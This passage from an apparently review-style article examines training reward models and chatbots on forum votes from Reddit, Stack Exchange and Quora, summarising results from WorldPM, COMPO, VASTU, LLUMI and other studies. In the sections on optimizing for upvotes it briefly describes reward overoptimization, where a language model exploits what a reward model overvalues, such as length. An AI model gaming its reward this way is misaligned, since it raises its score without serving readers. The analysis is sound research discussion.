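The team then fine-tuned the models on seven sets of labels: the TL;DR comparisons, choices of the most sensible continuation of a passage, and five sets of moral judgments. Preference pretraining on each of the three sources improved accuracy when labels were scarce, though the paper shows the gain from each source only in charts. With 500 labelled pairs, pretraining on a mixture of the sources clearly helped models above about a billion parameters but not smaller ones. The benefit was smaller with 5,000 pairs. About 70% of the mixture came from Stack Exchange, so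 the mixture's results are weak evidence about Reddit.

Two further experiments used Reddit alone. In the first, the team varied the loss. Training only to rank the comments helped when there were very few labels, but with more labels the model ended up worse than one without preference pretraining. Training only to imitate the better comment made little difference. The two together worked well:

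$$L = L_{\text{ranking}} + L_{\text{imitation of the better comment}}.$$

Askell and colleagues suspect that a model trained only to rank learns trivial features such as length or common words, and that predicting the comment's text forces it to learn more about the language.

The second experiment kept the better Reddit comment but replaced the worse one with text from a language model. This version transferred better to the passage continuations and somewhat better to TL;DR, perhaps because both tasks contain machine-written text. It used votes only to choose the better comment, so the model wasn't trained on the order of the two human comments. The benefit of preference pretraining on Reddit therefore doesn't prove that this order carries much information about quality.

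The team also tried a cruder label, splitting each pair into two separate judgments that rated the winning comment "good" and the losing one "bad". Compared with ordinary ranking, this raised accuracy after fine-tuning by about 5 points with 500 labelled pairs and 2 points with 5,000.

Their explanation suggests that it matters how closely votes match annotators' judgments, because a model that has learned a detailed ranking from one source may have to unlearn it if annotators rank replies differently. To test this, the team gave 676 symbols an arbitrary order and pretrained models on versions of that order with 10, 40, 160 or 640 random swaps. The more scrambled the order, the more slowly the models learned the true one, and beyond a certain level of scrambling they did worse than models with no pretraining. By analogy, pretraining on votes from a forum whose tastes differ too much from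 the annotators' could do harm.

### Reddit, Quora and Stack Exchange

In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) from Alibaba's Qwen team and Fudan University compared forums more directly. They collected 800,000 pairs each from Reddit, Stack Exchange and Quora, and trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on each set. Each pair consisted of two replies with different net votes, chosen at random from the same post.

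They tested the models on five benchmarks. The first uses choices by visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two chatbots' answers. The second pairs correct answers with incorrect ones in subjects such as mathematics and programming. RMB relies mainly on GPT-4's judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness, with human checks. RewardBench and RM-Bench cover chat, reasoning and safety, and include answers with deliberate flaws.

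| Training pairs | Human chat preferences | Correct answers | RMB | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 55.1 | 59.4 | 59.5 | 77.0 | 60.7 |
| Quora | 60.2 | 57.7 | 66.1 | 69.0 | 60.9 |
| Stack Exchange | 62.8 | 62.1 | 76.7 | 84.4 | 72.5 |
| Stack Exchange, mathematics only | 62.9 | 62.0 | 75.0 | 83.3 | 75.0 |

Guessing would score 50 on the human chat preferences. The best reward model in the paper reaches about 68, but it has 72 billion parameters and was also trained on other preference data. So the Reddit model's 55.1 is weak, and the Stack Exchange model's 62.8 is fairly good. The Reddit model beat the Quora model at recognizing correct answers and on RewardBench. Its scores were weakest relative to the other sites' results on the two benchmarks that rely most on someone's overall preference.

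Subject matter probably isn't the main reason for Stack Exchange's results, even though the network has a lot of programming and mathematics, which also feature in the benchmarks. When Wang and colleagues left out the main programming and mathematics sites and trained a model on the other 170 or so, it scored 62.7 on human chat preferences and 85.7 on RewardBench.

Exposure may affect which responses win their pairs. The paper describes no timestamp rule, so some early Reddit comments may have won because they had a head start. Most Stack Exchange questions have fewer than six answers, which gives each answer a better chance of being read. This explanation is conjecture, since the team didn't measure exposure on any of the sites.

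The sites also differ in what people write. Stack Exchange answers are rarely very short and its moderators are strict, so a typical pair may resemble two chatbot answers more than a pair of Reddit comments does. Stack Exchange also lets the person who asked the question accept an answer, which Wang and colleagues count as one extra upvote. This adds one person's judgment to the label, although a single vote can't change many pairs. The choice of subreddits may matter too, since Stanford selected forums for helpful replies and the WorldPM paper doesn't report doing so.

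An experiment with Quora data suggests that label quality accounts for much of the difference between sites. Wang and colleagues used an existing reward model with 72 billion parameters to score both replies in each pair, and dropped the pairs in which its scores contradicted the votes. The score from training on Quora pairs rose from 66.1 to 76.1 on RMB and from 69.0 to 85.4 on RewardBench, about level with Stack Exchange. The same filter hardly changed the results for Stack Exchange. They report no such test for Reddit, where filtering could well help too.

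Wang and colleagues nevertheless argue against using an existing reward model to filter the pairs, because the new model then learns the old one's preferences. They also trained models on only the discarded pairs, with the votes as labels. The model trained on the pairs where the reward model's scores most strongly contradicted the votes scored 15.8 on RewardBench, so far below chance that reversing its choices would have given 84.2. Wang and colleagues interpret the contradictions as genuine human preferences, not noise. But they selected these pairs because they conflict with a reward model that does well on RewardBench, so a model trained on them would do badly whether the votes were mistaken or reflected a different taste.

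Another of their experiments casts doubt on the common practice of filtering out pairs with small vote gaps. On Stack Exchange, training on pairs separated by one or two votes worked about as well as training on pairs separated by eleven or more, scoring 63.1 against 62.5 on human chat preferences. The model trained on small gaps did worse on RewardBench (79.9 against 85.2) and better on RM-Bench (75.2 against 71.1). Stanford had found that larger gaps helped on r/AskCulinary. The two results are compatible if exposure is more even on Stack Exchange, making a narrow lead there a more reliable sign of preference than on Reddit.

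### What 15 million pairs added

Wang and colleagues later trained models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on about 15 million pairs. All the pairs came from Stack Exchange, so the results aren't evidence that 15 million Reddit pairs would produce the same gains.

With more pairs, models of every size got better at spotting answers that contained planted errors or missed the question. Only the largest model improved on every test of recognizing correct answers in mathematics, science and programming. The middle one improved on some of these tests and got worse on others, and the smallest improved on none. The largest model's training loss fell suddenly at about 12.6 million pairs. Wang and colleagues call this a "moment of epiphany" and suggest that the model had found a more general way to represent preferences, but the drop occurred in a single run and could have another cause.

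As training went on, the models kept getting better at predicting held-out Stack Exchange votes, but their loss on overall preferences, as measured by Chatbot Arena choices, trained annotators' ratings and GPT-4's judgments, soon stopped falling or rose. This is the clearest evidence in these studies that a model can get better at predicting votes without getting better at predicting an individual's choice.

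Style explains part of the gap, because the models relied less on length and formatting as they trained, while Chatbot Arena visitors and GPT-4 tend to favour longer, more heavily formatted answers. When the team adjusted for both, the largest model did better than the middle one on most of these tests, but more training data still brought no clear gain. The disagreement here isn't necessarily evidence against the votes, because the individual judgments have biases of their own.

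The large model was more useful as a starting point for learning from annotators. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the 72-billion-parameter model on three preference datasets, both with and without first training it on the 15 million pairs. HelpSteer2 contains about 7,000 comparisons by trained annotators, UltraFeedback supplied about 100,000 labelled by GPT-4, and RLHFlow supplied about 800,000.

| Test | HelpSteer2 (7,000) | UltraFeedback (100,000) | RLHFlow (800,000) |
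|---|---|---|---|
| Human chat preferences | 64.8 → 66.7 | 65.1 → 66.9 | 68.1 → 68.9 |
| Correct answers, mathematics | 69.9 → 77.2 | 72.8 → 78.2 | 79.4 → 83.0 |
| Correct code | 60.8 → 69.3 | 67.3 → 70.2 | 72.2 → 73.5 |
| Harmlessness | 69.4 → 70.3 | 69.6 → 68.4 | 60.5 → 60.0 |

The gains were usually largest with the fewest labels, as Askell and colleagues had found four years earlier. Safety results were mixed. The gains were larger for correctness than for human preferences, which suggests that the model learned more from the votes about which answers are right than about which ones people like. This makes sense for a site where users vote down wrong answers.

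The team also trained two 72-billion-parameter reward models on their own preference data, after first training one of them on the 15 million pairs. They then used each reward model to train a 32-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning. On their in-house tests, the model trained with the reward model that had first learned from the pairs scored 7.9 points higher in programming, 5.0 in following instructions, 4.6 in creative writing, 2.3 in mathematics and 1.1 in open questions.

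### Fine-tuning a chatbot on Reddit pairs

A developer may want to skip the reward model and train a chatbot on vote-based pairs directly. Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, tried this in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*. They started from Tülu 2, a 13-billion-parameter chatbot that had already gone through supervised fine-tuning, and used DPO to train a separate copy on each of 14 preference datasets. The following table shows some of the results, with the average over six areas in the last column:

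| Training data | Pairs | Coding | Truthfulness | Safety | Following instructions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 45.1 | 56.6 | 91.8 | 44.2 | 56.8 |
| SHP-2 | 500,000 | 40.3 | 62.2 | 90.4 | 45.6 | 56.9 |
| Stack Exchange | 500,000 | 39.6 | 67.4 | 92.6 | 44.6 | 57.8 |
| Chatbot Arena, 2024 | 34,269 | 37.7 | 56.7 | 58.1 | 50.7 | 51.5 |
| HelpSteer | 9,270 | 46.5 | 60.3 | 92.5 | 45.2 | 58.0 |
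| UltraFeedback | 60,908 | 45.9 | 69.3 | 91.9 | 52.8 | 61.0 |

Training on half a million pairs from SHP-2 left the average score almost unchanged. Truthfulness rose by 5.6 points, coding fell by 4.8, and the other areas moved by less than 1.5. UltraFeedback raised the average by 4.2 points with about an eighth as many pairs. The team sampled from all of SHP-2, including its Stack Exchange answers, so the small effect doesn't come from Reddit data alone.

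The rise in truthfulness could come from more cautious answering rather than from facts learned from forum users. The team measured truthfulness with TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and used trained classifiers to judge the answers. The score on a separate test of factual knowledge stayed at 55.4, and Ivison and colleagues note that preference training mostly affects style and chat-related abilities. The gain may also need a lot of data. With 60,908 Stack Exchange pairs instead of 500,000, truthfulness was 56.2, slightly below the starting model's score.

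The fall in coding may come partly from DPO. When the team trained on the same 60,908 Stack Exchange pairs with both methods, the coding score was 42.4 with DPO and 46.4 with PPO. DPO trains directly on the forum answers, which a chatbot would seldom write itself, while PPO trains on the chatbot's own answers and uses the forum pairs only to train the reward model. For Reddit pairs, training a reward model is probably the better first step, although the team didn't run this comparison on SHP-2.

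UltraFeedback has advantages over SHP-2. Its answers come from language models, its prompts are varied, and GPT-4 scored each answer on separate qualities. The labels seem to matter more than the quality of the answers. When Ivison and colleagues limited UltraFeedback to answers by strong, middling or weak models, the average scores were 57.3, 58.1 and 57.5. This suggests that relabelling Reddit pairs by separate qualities might improve them more than finding better-written comments. The tests may also favour UltraFeedback, since some of the instruction-following scores come from a language-model judge whose ratings could resemble GPT-4's.

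The Chatbot Arena result suggests that individual choices are not always better labels than votes. Visitors compared two answers side by side, as they would in a good preference study, but the trained model's safety score fell from 91.8 to 58.1. How useful individual judgments are depends on who makes them and what question they answer.

Large developers have also mixed vote-based pairs into bigger collections. Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) lists about 75,000 SHP comparisons, less than 3% of the roughly 2.9 million used for its reward models. Stack Exchange supplied about a million, and Meta's annotators about 1.4 million. SHP's share was too small to tell from Llama 2's performance whether it helped.

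### Optimizing for upvotes

As one test of implicit language Q-learning (ILQL), Snell, Kostrikov and colleagues trained a model on Reddit comments in 2022 with upvotes as the goal. ILQL is a form of offline reinforcement learning, which uses a fixed collection of texts with rewards attached and doesn't need new ones generated during training, so old comments with known scores suit it well.

ILQL estimates $Q(h,a)$, the reward to expect after adding token $a$ to the text so far, $h$, and $V(h)$, the reward to expect from a good continuation of $h$. When the model writes, these estimates shift the probabilities of an ordinary language model $\pi_0$:

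$$\pi(a \mid h) \propto \pi_0(a \mid h)\, \exp\big(k\,[Q(h,a) - V(h)]\big).$$

The constant $k$ sets how strongly the estimates $Q$ and $V$ change the probability of each word. Suppose two words are equally likely at first, and $Q$ is 0.7 above $V$ for one and 0.7 below it for the other. The first word becomes about four times as likely as the second with $k = 1$, and about 67 times as likely with $k = 3$. When $k$ is large, a small error in the estimates can therefore dominate what the model writes.

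A new comment has no votes, so its reward has to come from a model that predicts upvotes. A high score shows that the method can produce comments that this model predicts will get upvotes, but not that readers would actually upvote them.

A simple calculation shows how much an imperfect reward can achieve. Suppose the reward and a reader's opinion follow a joint normal distribution with correlation $\rho$. The reward model then picks the reply that the reader prefers with probability

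$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin \rho}{\pi},$$

and if it chooses the best of $n$ replies, the reader's opinion of that reply is on average $\rho\, m_n$ standard deviations above the mean, where $m_n$ is the expected maximum of $n$ draws from a standard normal distribution. A reward model that matches the reader 62% of the time has a correlation of about 0.37. For 64 replies, $m_n$ is about 2.35, so the chosen reply is about 0.9 standard deviations better than average. Even a weak reward helps under these assumptions.

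In the LitBench reader study, the link appears much weaker for machine-written stories. Out of 64 stories, readers preferred the one the reward model scored highest to the one it scored lowest by 57% to 41%. Under the same assumptions, that implies a correlation of about 0.06, or a 52% chance that the model scores the reader's choice higher when given two random stories. The estimate is rough because it rests on 40 prompts, but it suggests that selecting stories by predicted votes has little benefit.

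In this calculation, more selection never makes the results worse, because the correlation is the same for extreme replies as for ordinary ones. Real reward models can fail on extreme replies, as OpenAI's did on TL;DR, because training pushes the language model toward whatever the reward model overvalues.

Length is the best-documented risk. Early in training, one of Wang and colleagues' models was right in 82% of pairs where the longer answer had won, but in only 57% of pairs where the shorter one had. On an equal mix of the two, it would pick the longer answer about 62% of the time, even though the longer answer would have won only half the time. When the team's reward models chose the best of 256 answers, the chosen answers became shorter as the models saw more pairs, and the 72-billion-parameter model chose shorter answers than the 7-billion-parameter model. A small reward model trained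 on few vote-based pairs is therefore the most likely to push a chatbot toward long answers.

Other excesses would depend on the forum. Winning stories in LitBench often had a twist or a good joke, so a model overoptimized for this reward might end every story with one. This is a guess, but a developer can test it by having people compare samples from several stages of training without seeing the rewards. If the reward keeps rising after readers' preference has levelled off, further training is probably teaching the model to raise its predicted score without writing better stories.

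## Training on one community's votes

A model trained on one subreddit's votes may not predict another's. According to Stanford, a reward model trained on cooking questions from r/AskCulinary will do poorly on car questions from r/AskCarGuys. Even a model trained on all 18 subreddits in Stanford Human Preferences (SHP) predicts votes correctly about 65% of the time in some subreddits and 80% in others.

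Both facts could be true even if communities want the same things from an answer. A model trained only on cooking comments may be unable to recognize a good diagnosis of an engine noise. Some of the spread in accuracy may also be due to chance. r/AskCarGuys has only 117 test pairs, so a model with a true accuracy of 72% could easily score between 64% and 80%. In r/AskEngineers, which has 2,638 test pairs, chance would change the score by less than 2 points.

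### Local taste or general preference

Suppose someone asks both r/askscience and r/explainlikeimfive why ice floats. One reply explains that hydrogen bonds hold the molecules of ice in an open lattice, which makes ice about 8% less dense than water. Another compares freezing to people in a jostling crowd who stop and hold hands at arm's length, so they take up more room. Readers of r/askscience would probably prefer the first reply, while readers of r/explainlikeimfive would probably prefer the second.

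In an invented example, the technical reply wins 80% of such pairs in r/askscience and 30% in r/explainlikeimfive. A model given equal numbers of both, without the subreddit's name, does best by always choosing the technical reply, and is right 55% of the time. A model given the name can choose the other reply in r/explainlikeimfive, and is right 75% of the time. The name improves accuracy only when it changes the model's choice, so if the technical reply won 70% of pairs in r/explainlikeimfive instead, both models would be right 75% of the time.

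The best argument for using the community as an input is that pooling votes can make two consistent standards look like noise. If two communities clearly favour different responses, a model trained on their pooled votes would treat the choice as nearly a coin toss. Lin and Wei (2026) add in *CommunityBench* that one universal standard pushes aside minority norms, while a separate model for each person needs more data than most people supply. Modelling each community is a compromise, because its members share some norms and together produce enough votes to learn from.

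There is some evidence that these norms differ. Li, Sclar and colleagues (2025), in *PrefPalette*, trained models to predict votes while estimating how much each subreddit values qualities such as humour and empathy. Wordier comments did slightly better in r/AskHistorians (a weak correlation of 0.12) and slightly worse in r/HighQualityGifs (−0.06).

The best argument for pooling votes across communities is that most of what makes a reply good is the same everywhere. A reply that answers the question clearly should beat one that misses it in almost any forum. Pooling supplies more examples of such comparisons and dilutes the influence of any one subreddit's in-jokes and heavy voters. It also suits a general chatbot, whose users' questions aren't tied to a subreddit. The WorldPM results partly support this view, since training on Stack Exchange votes helped on tests drawn from other sources.

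Goyal, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *VASTU*, compared the two approaches directly. They took 75,000 comments from 15 subreddits, including r/askscience, and trained models to distinguish comments in the top 5% of scores for their subreddit from those in the bottom 70%. The table gives the chance that a model ranks a random high-scoring comment above a random low-scoring one:

| Model | One model for all 15 subreddits | A separate model for each |
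|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| XGBoost | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| BERT | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| ModernBERT | 0.73 | 0.74 |

The local models always did better than the pooled model, but by only 0.01 for the two language models, BERT and ModernBERT. A pooled model evidently learns most of what a local one does. But each local model trained on about 4,000 comments and the pooled model on about 60,000, so local votes were far more informative per comment.

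In another of the team's tests, seeing the comment the author was replying to helped a fine-tuned model with 4 billion parameters more than seeing the subreddit's name and description. Adding the name and description raised the model's score from 0.65 to 0.66, while adding the earlier comment raised it to 0.71. The comments date from 2016 and 2017, and the task leaves out middling comments, so the gaps could differ for ordinary preference pairs today.

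### Giving the model the subreddit's name

In *COMPO*, Kumar, Park and colleagues (2024) tested whether a language model writes better replies if it knows which community will read them. They chose 187 subreddits in five groups, each containing forums with similar topics but different members or norms. For example, r/AskHistorians and r/history get similar questions, but only r/AskHistorians requires detailed answers with sources.

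The team used Stanford's timestamp rule, required the preferred comment to have at least twice the other's score, and took at most five pairs per thread. They kept only posts that asked a question, and dropped pairs in which one comment had more than five times as many sentences as the other. This left about 1.37 million training pairs, just over half of them from the group on gender and sexuality.

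To tell the model about the community, they put the subreddit's name in front of the question. The model then learns $p(y \mid x, c)$, the probability of reply $y$ given question $x$ and community $c$, where an ordinary model learns $p(y \mid x)$. They first trained reward models this way, starting from Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters:

| Group | Subreddits | Test pairs | Accuracy without the name | Accuracy with the name |
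|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 71 | 4,263 | 66.1% | 66.2% |
| History | 5 | 714 | 64.1% | 65.2% |
| Finance | 11 | 6,005 | 65.7% | 66.0% |
| Gender and sexuality | 37 | 18,412 | 63.3% | 64.5% |
| Politics | 63 | 6,431 | 63.4% | 64.2% |

The gains are small. The 1.1-point gain in history amounts to about eight pairs, which could be chance. The 1.2-point gain in gender and sexuality amounts to about 220 pairs, which probably isn't chance. A gain of 1.2 points would result if the name changed the model's choice in 4% of pairs and the new choice was right 65% of the time. In the other 96%, the pooled preference would do just as well.

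Some questions already give the subreddit away (a post about root canals probably comes from r/dentistry), but this explains little of why the gains were small. Kumar and colleagues trained a classifier to guess the subreddit from the post, and found that the subreddit's name helped the finished language model less when the classifier was confident. The effect was statistically significant but tiny. They estimated that lowering the classifier's confidence in the right subreddit from 100% to 10% would raise the chance of beating the model without the name from 55% to about 56%.

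For the main experiment, they fine-tuned Llama 2 on the preferred comments and then applied DPO, once with the subreddit's name throughout and once without it. GPT-4 judged which of two replies would get more upvotes in the subreddit in question:

| Group | Named DPO beats unnamed DPO | Unnamed DPO beats plain fine-tuning | Named DPO beats plain fine-tuning | Right name beats a random one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
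| Finance | 56.7% | 56.1% | 57.0% | 52.2% |
| Science | 55.6% | 55.3% | 56.2% | 55.8% |
| History | 62.3% | 62.9% | 64.5% | 56.2% |
| Politics | 59.7% | 58.2% | 59.9% | 58.8% |
| Gender and sexuality | 55.0% | 55.1% | 55.6% | 54.0% |

The named model won every direct comparison with the unnamed one. Its replies also got worse when the researchers gave it the name of a random subreddit from the same group, most of all in politics, so it had learned something about particular communities. Supervised fine-tuning alone didn't achieve this, since adding the name at that stage changed the win rate by about 2 points or less in every group except history.

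But the middle columns suggest a much smaller benefit. In politics, the two DPO models beat plain fine-tuning 59.9% and 58.2% of the time. From those rates, the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that the named model would win about 52% of direct comparisons, but it won 59.7%. The other groups show the same mismatch. Perhaps a community's tone or opinions affect GPT-4's choice mainly when two replies are otherwise alike. If so, knowing the community helps, but matters less than the general quality of the reply.

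GPT-4 may also reward a stereotype of a subreddit, so the team recruited people to judge replies for eight subreddits. Three people judged each of 239 pairs. They favoured the named model in 46.5% of the 717 judgments and the unnamed one in 37.1%, with the rest ties. The margin of error on that gap is about as large as the gap, after allowing for three people having judged the same pair. The named model did best in r/Conservative (50.6% against 27.6%), while the results for the history subreddits were mixed.

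The annotators guessed which reply the subreddit would upvote, rather than choosing the one they found more helpful, and worked under instructions to treat factual errors as minor. Only 58% had used the subreddit at least occasionally before the study. Their agreement was modest, with a Fleiss's kappa of 0.36, even though the team sometimes recruited extra annotators and kept the three who agreed most.

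### A community and its members

In one example, a member of r/Conservative asks for a news source that is right about 90% of the time. The unnamed model recommends CNN, the *New York Times* and the BBC, among others, and the named model recommends *Reason*, *National Review*, Bloomberg and Fox News. All three judges thought the second reply would do better in the subreddit, and they are probably right. But it may not be the better reply for the person who asked, who may already read those outlets and want something else.

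The experiment shows that a model can learn what tends to get votes in a subreddit, but it can't show what any one member wants, because the scores combine everyone's votes. A model that follows the majority disappoints members with other preferences, and naming the subreddit won't help them. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that they treat each community's preferences as uniform because Reddit doesn't release individual votes. The two r/teenagers feeds that He and colleagues built show how much members of one subreddit can differ.

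Lin and Wei try to recover this disagreement by estimating how a community's support divides among about four comments on the same post. They use each comment's score and the post's share of upvotes. But if one comment has 30 upvotes and another has 20, it doesn't follow that 60% of voters prefer the first, since the same 20 people may have upvoted both. The division also depends on how many people saw each comment.

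They also suggest treating a person as a mixture of the communities they belong to, and report that a model trained on community preferences predicted individuals' survey answers better than prompting did. This may give a useful first guess about a new user, but the user's own choices should soon be more informative.

### Votes on replies to people in distress

The case for using one community's votes seems strong in mental health support, where good replies follow norms that people in unrelated communities have little reason to learn. *LLUMI* uses votes from r/SuicideWatch, a closely moderated subreddit where people in crisis seek support from strangers. The aim is a small model that helps volunteers write replies and can run on an organization's own computers, so that sensitive posts never leave them.

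The team fine-tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct on 42,503 comments, taking up to three of the highest-scoring replies to each post. They then used DPO on 4,390 pairs, some of which had a model-written reply as the rejected one. In the pairs of human comments, the preferred one came from the top 2% by score and the rejected one from the bottom 15%, with a gap of at least 15 points. The paper describes no control for posting time, so some of the rejected human comments may have scored low only because they were posted late.

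Next, the team asked crowdworkers to rate replies from Reddit, from OpenAI's GPT-5-nano and from their own model. They turned these ratings into 675 new pairs for a second round of DPO, then tested the result on other posts. Across both phases, 210 people gave 1,680 sets of ratings on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Quality | Reddit comments, first phase | GPT-5-nano, first phase | Model after one round | GPT-5-nano, second phase | Model after two rounds |
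|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 2.93 | 4.27 | 4.36 | 4.34 | 4.41 |
| Connection | 2.69 | 3.87 | 3.98 | 3.97 | 4.06 |
| Practical guidance | 2.28 | 4.39 | 4.04 | 4.32 | 4.24 |
| Safety | 3.15 | 4.52 | 4.47 | 4.59 | 4.49 |

The small model came close to GPT-5-nano and far surpassed the Reddit comments. The second round narrowed the gap with GPT-5-nano in practical guidance from 0.35 points to 0.08. It brought no such improvement in safety, though the differences there are too small to distinguish from chance.

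The votes may have contributed little to the result. The human evaluation didn't include Mistral before training, or a version trained on randomly chosen comments, so we don't know how well the model would have done without the votes. Its replies also don't read much like the community's. On a formality scale from 0 to 1, they averaged 0.98, while the Reddit comments averaged 0.53. Crowdworkers may have liked a polished style that Mistral already had.

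A second version of the assistant revises a volunteer's draft. It learned from revisions by GPT-5-nano rather than from examples labeled by votes. People preferred its revisions to the original comments 82% of the time, but gave them only 2.67 out of 5 for keeping the writer's style. The instructions for these revisions forbid emojis, clinical language and any mention of a crisis line or emergency service. These rules may make a reply sound more like Reddit, but someone in immediate danger may need to hear about those services. Raters judged safety by whether a reply avoided harmful, judgmental or risky suggestions, so they could give full marks to one that left those services out.

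Upvotes have a similar limitation. Most voters are bystanders, and *LLUMI* itself cautions that they may reward what feels good to them over what helps the person in distress. For example, someone who felt better after stopping an antidepressant might write a warm reply urging the poster to do the same. Readers could upvote it for its kindness without knowing that stopping suddenly can be dangerous. Moderators will remove some replies like this, but votes on the rest don't measure whether the advice is sound.

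On CounselBench, a set of mental health questions, the small model's rate of unsolicited medical advice was 0.10, compared with 0.01 for GPT-4, as scored by GPT-4.1. This gives some reason for concern, and a high empathy score can hide this kind of fault. However, the estimate is rough because the test had only 100 questions, and nobody has shown that votes caused the difference.

I think upvotes can help identify replies that sound supportive, but they are poor evidence that a reply is safe. Stanford advises against using SHP to reduce harm, and notes that the preferred comment isn't necessarily more factual. In a blind comparison for r/SuicideWatch, clinicians should rate the replies, and count dangerous advice and missing crisis information separately.

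### Choosing which votes to use

Training on one subreddit makes most sense when the model will serve that subreddit's readers, for example by ranking comments for them. The separate models in *VASTU* managed this with about 4,000 comments each. A model that writes replies probably needs more data, because human judges found no clear benefit for the history group in the subreddit-name experiment, even though it had 28,645 pairs.

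A local model also needs recent data. Li and colleagues' model, trained on votes from 2022, correctly predicted 84.9% of held-out pairs, averaged over 45 subreddits, but only 69.3% of pairs from January 2023. Tastes are unlikely to have changed that much so quickly, so the model may have learned about particular events or threads. A standard reward model's accuracy fell further, from 80.9% to 56.2%. The accuracy of *ValueScope* (2024), an earlier method for measuring community norms, fell from 83.7% to 68.0% in the same test. Developers should test on the most recent months of data, not on a random sample.

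If a model will serve several communities with overlapping questions, pooling their votes and adding the subreddit's name is the better default. Adding the name creates almost no overhead, and it helped most in politics and history, where forums discuss the same subjects by different standards. But the developer has to know which name to supply, because a random one made replies worse. For a general chatbot, the developer could pick the forum whose standard fits the request, such as r/askscience for a technical answer, but nobody has tested this on people who don't use Reddit.

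The *KARMA* experiment suggests that predicting votes better is not enough reason to keep the community's name in a reward model. Developers should have the intended users compare replies from chatbots trained with and without the name in the reward model.

Votes are best left out when a popular mistake could hurt someone and voters can't easily recognize it, as with medication or suicide risk. Forum posts can still serve as prompts, while clinicians supply the comparisons. A few hundred such judgments may help considerably, since the second round of training in *LLUMI* used only 675 pairs.

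Small forums may have too few votes to use. *Density-Guided Response Optimization* (2026) offers a way to train on the replies that a community has accepted, without comparing their scores. The method represents each accepted reply as a point in a space where similar texts lie close together, and ranks a new reply higher if many accepted ones lie nearby. This can teach a model the customs of a knitting or birdwatching forum. It would be a poor substitute for clinicians in r/SuicideWatch, because it would also rank dangerous advice highly if members often gave it.
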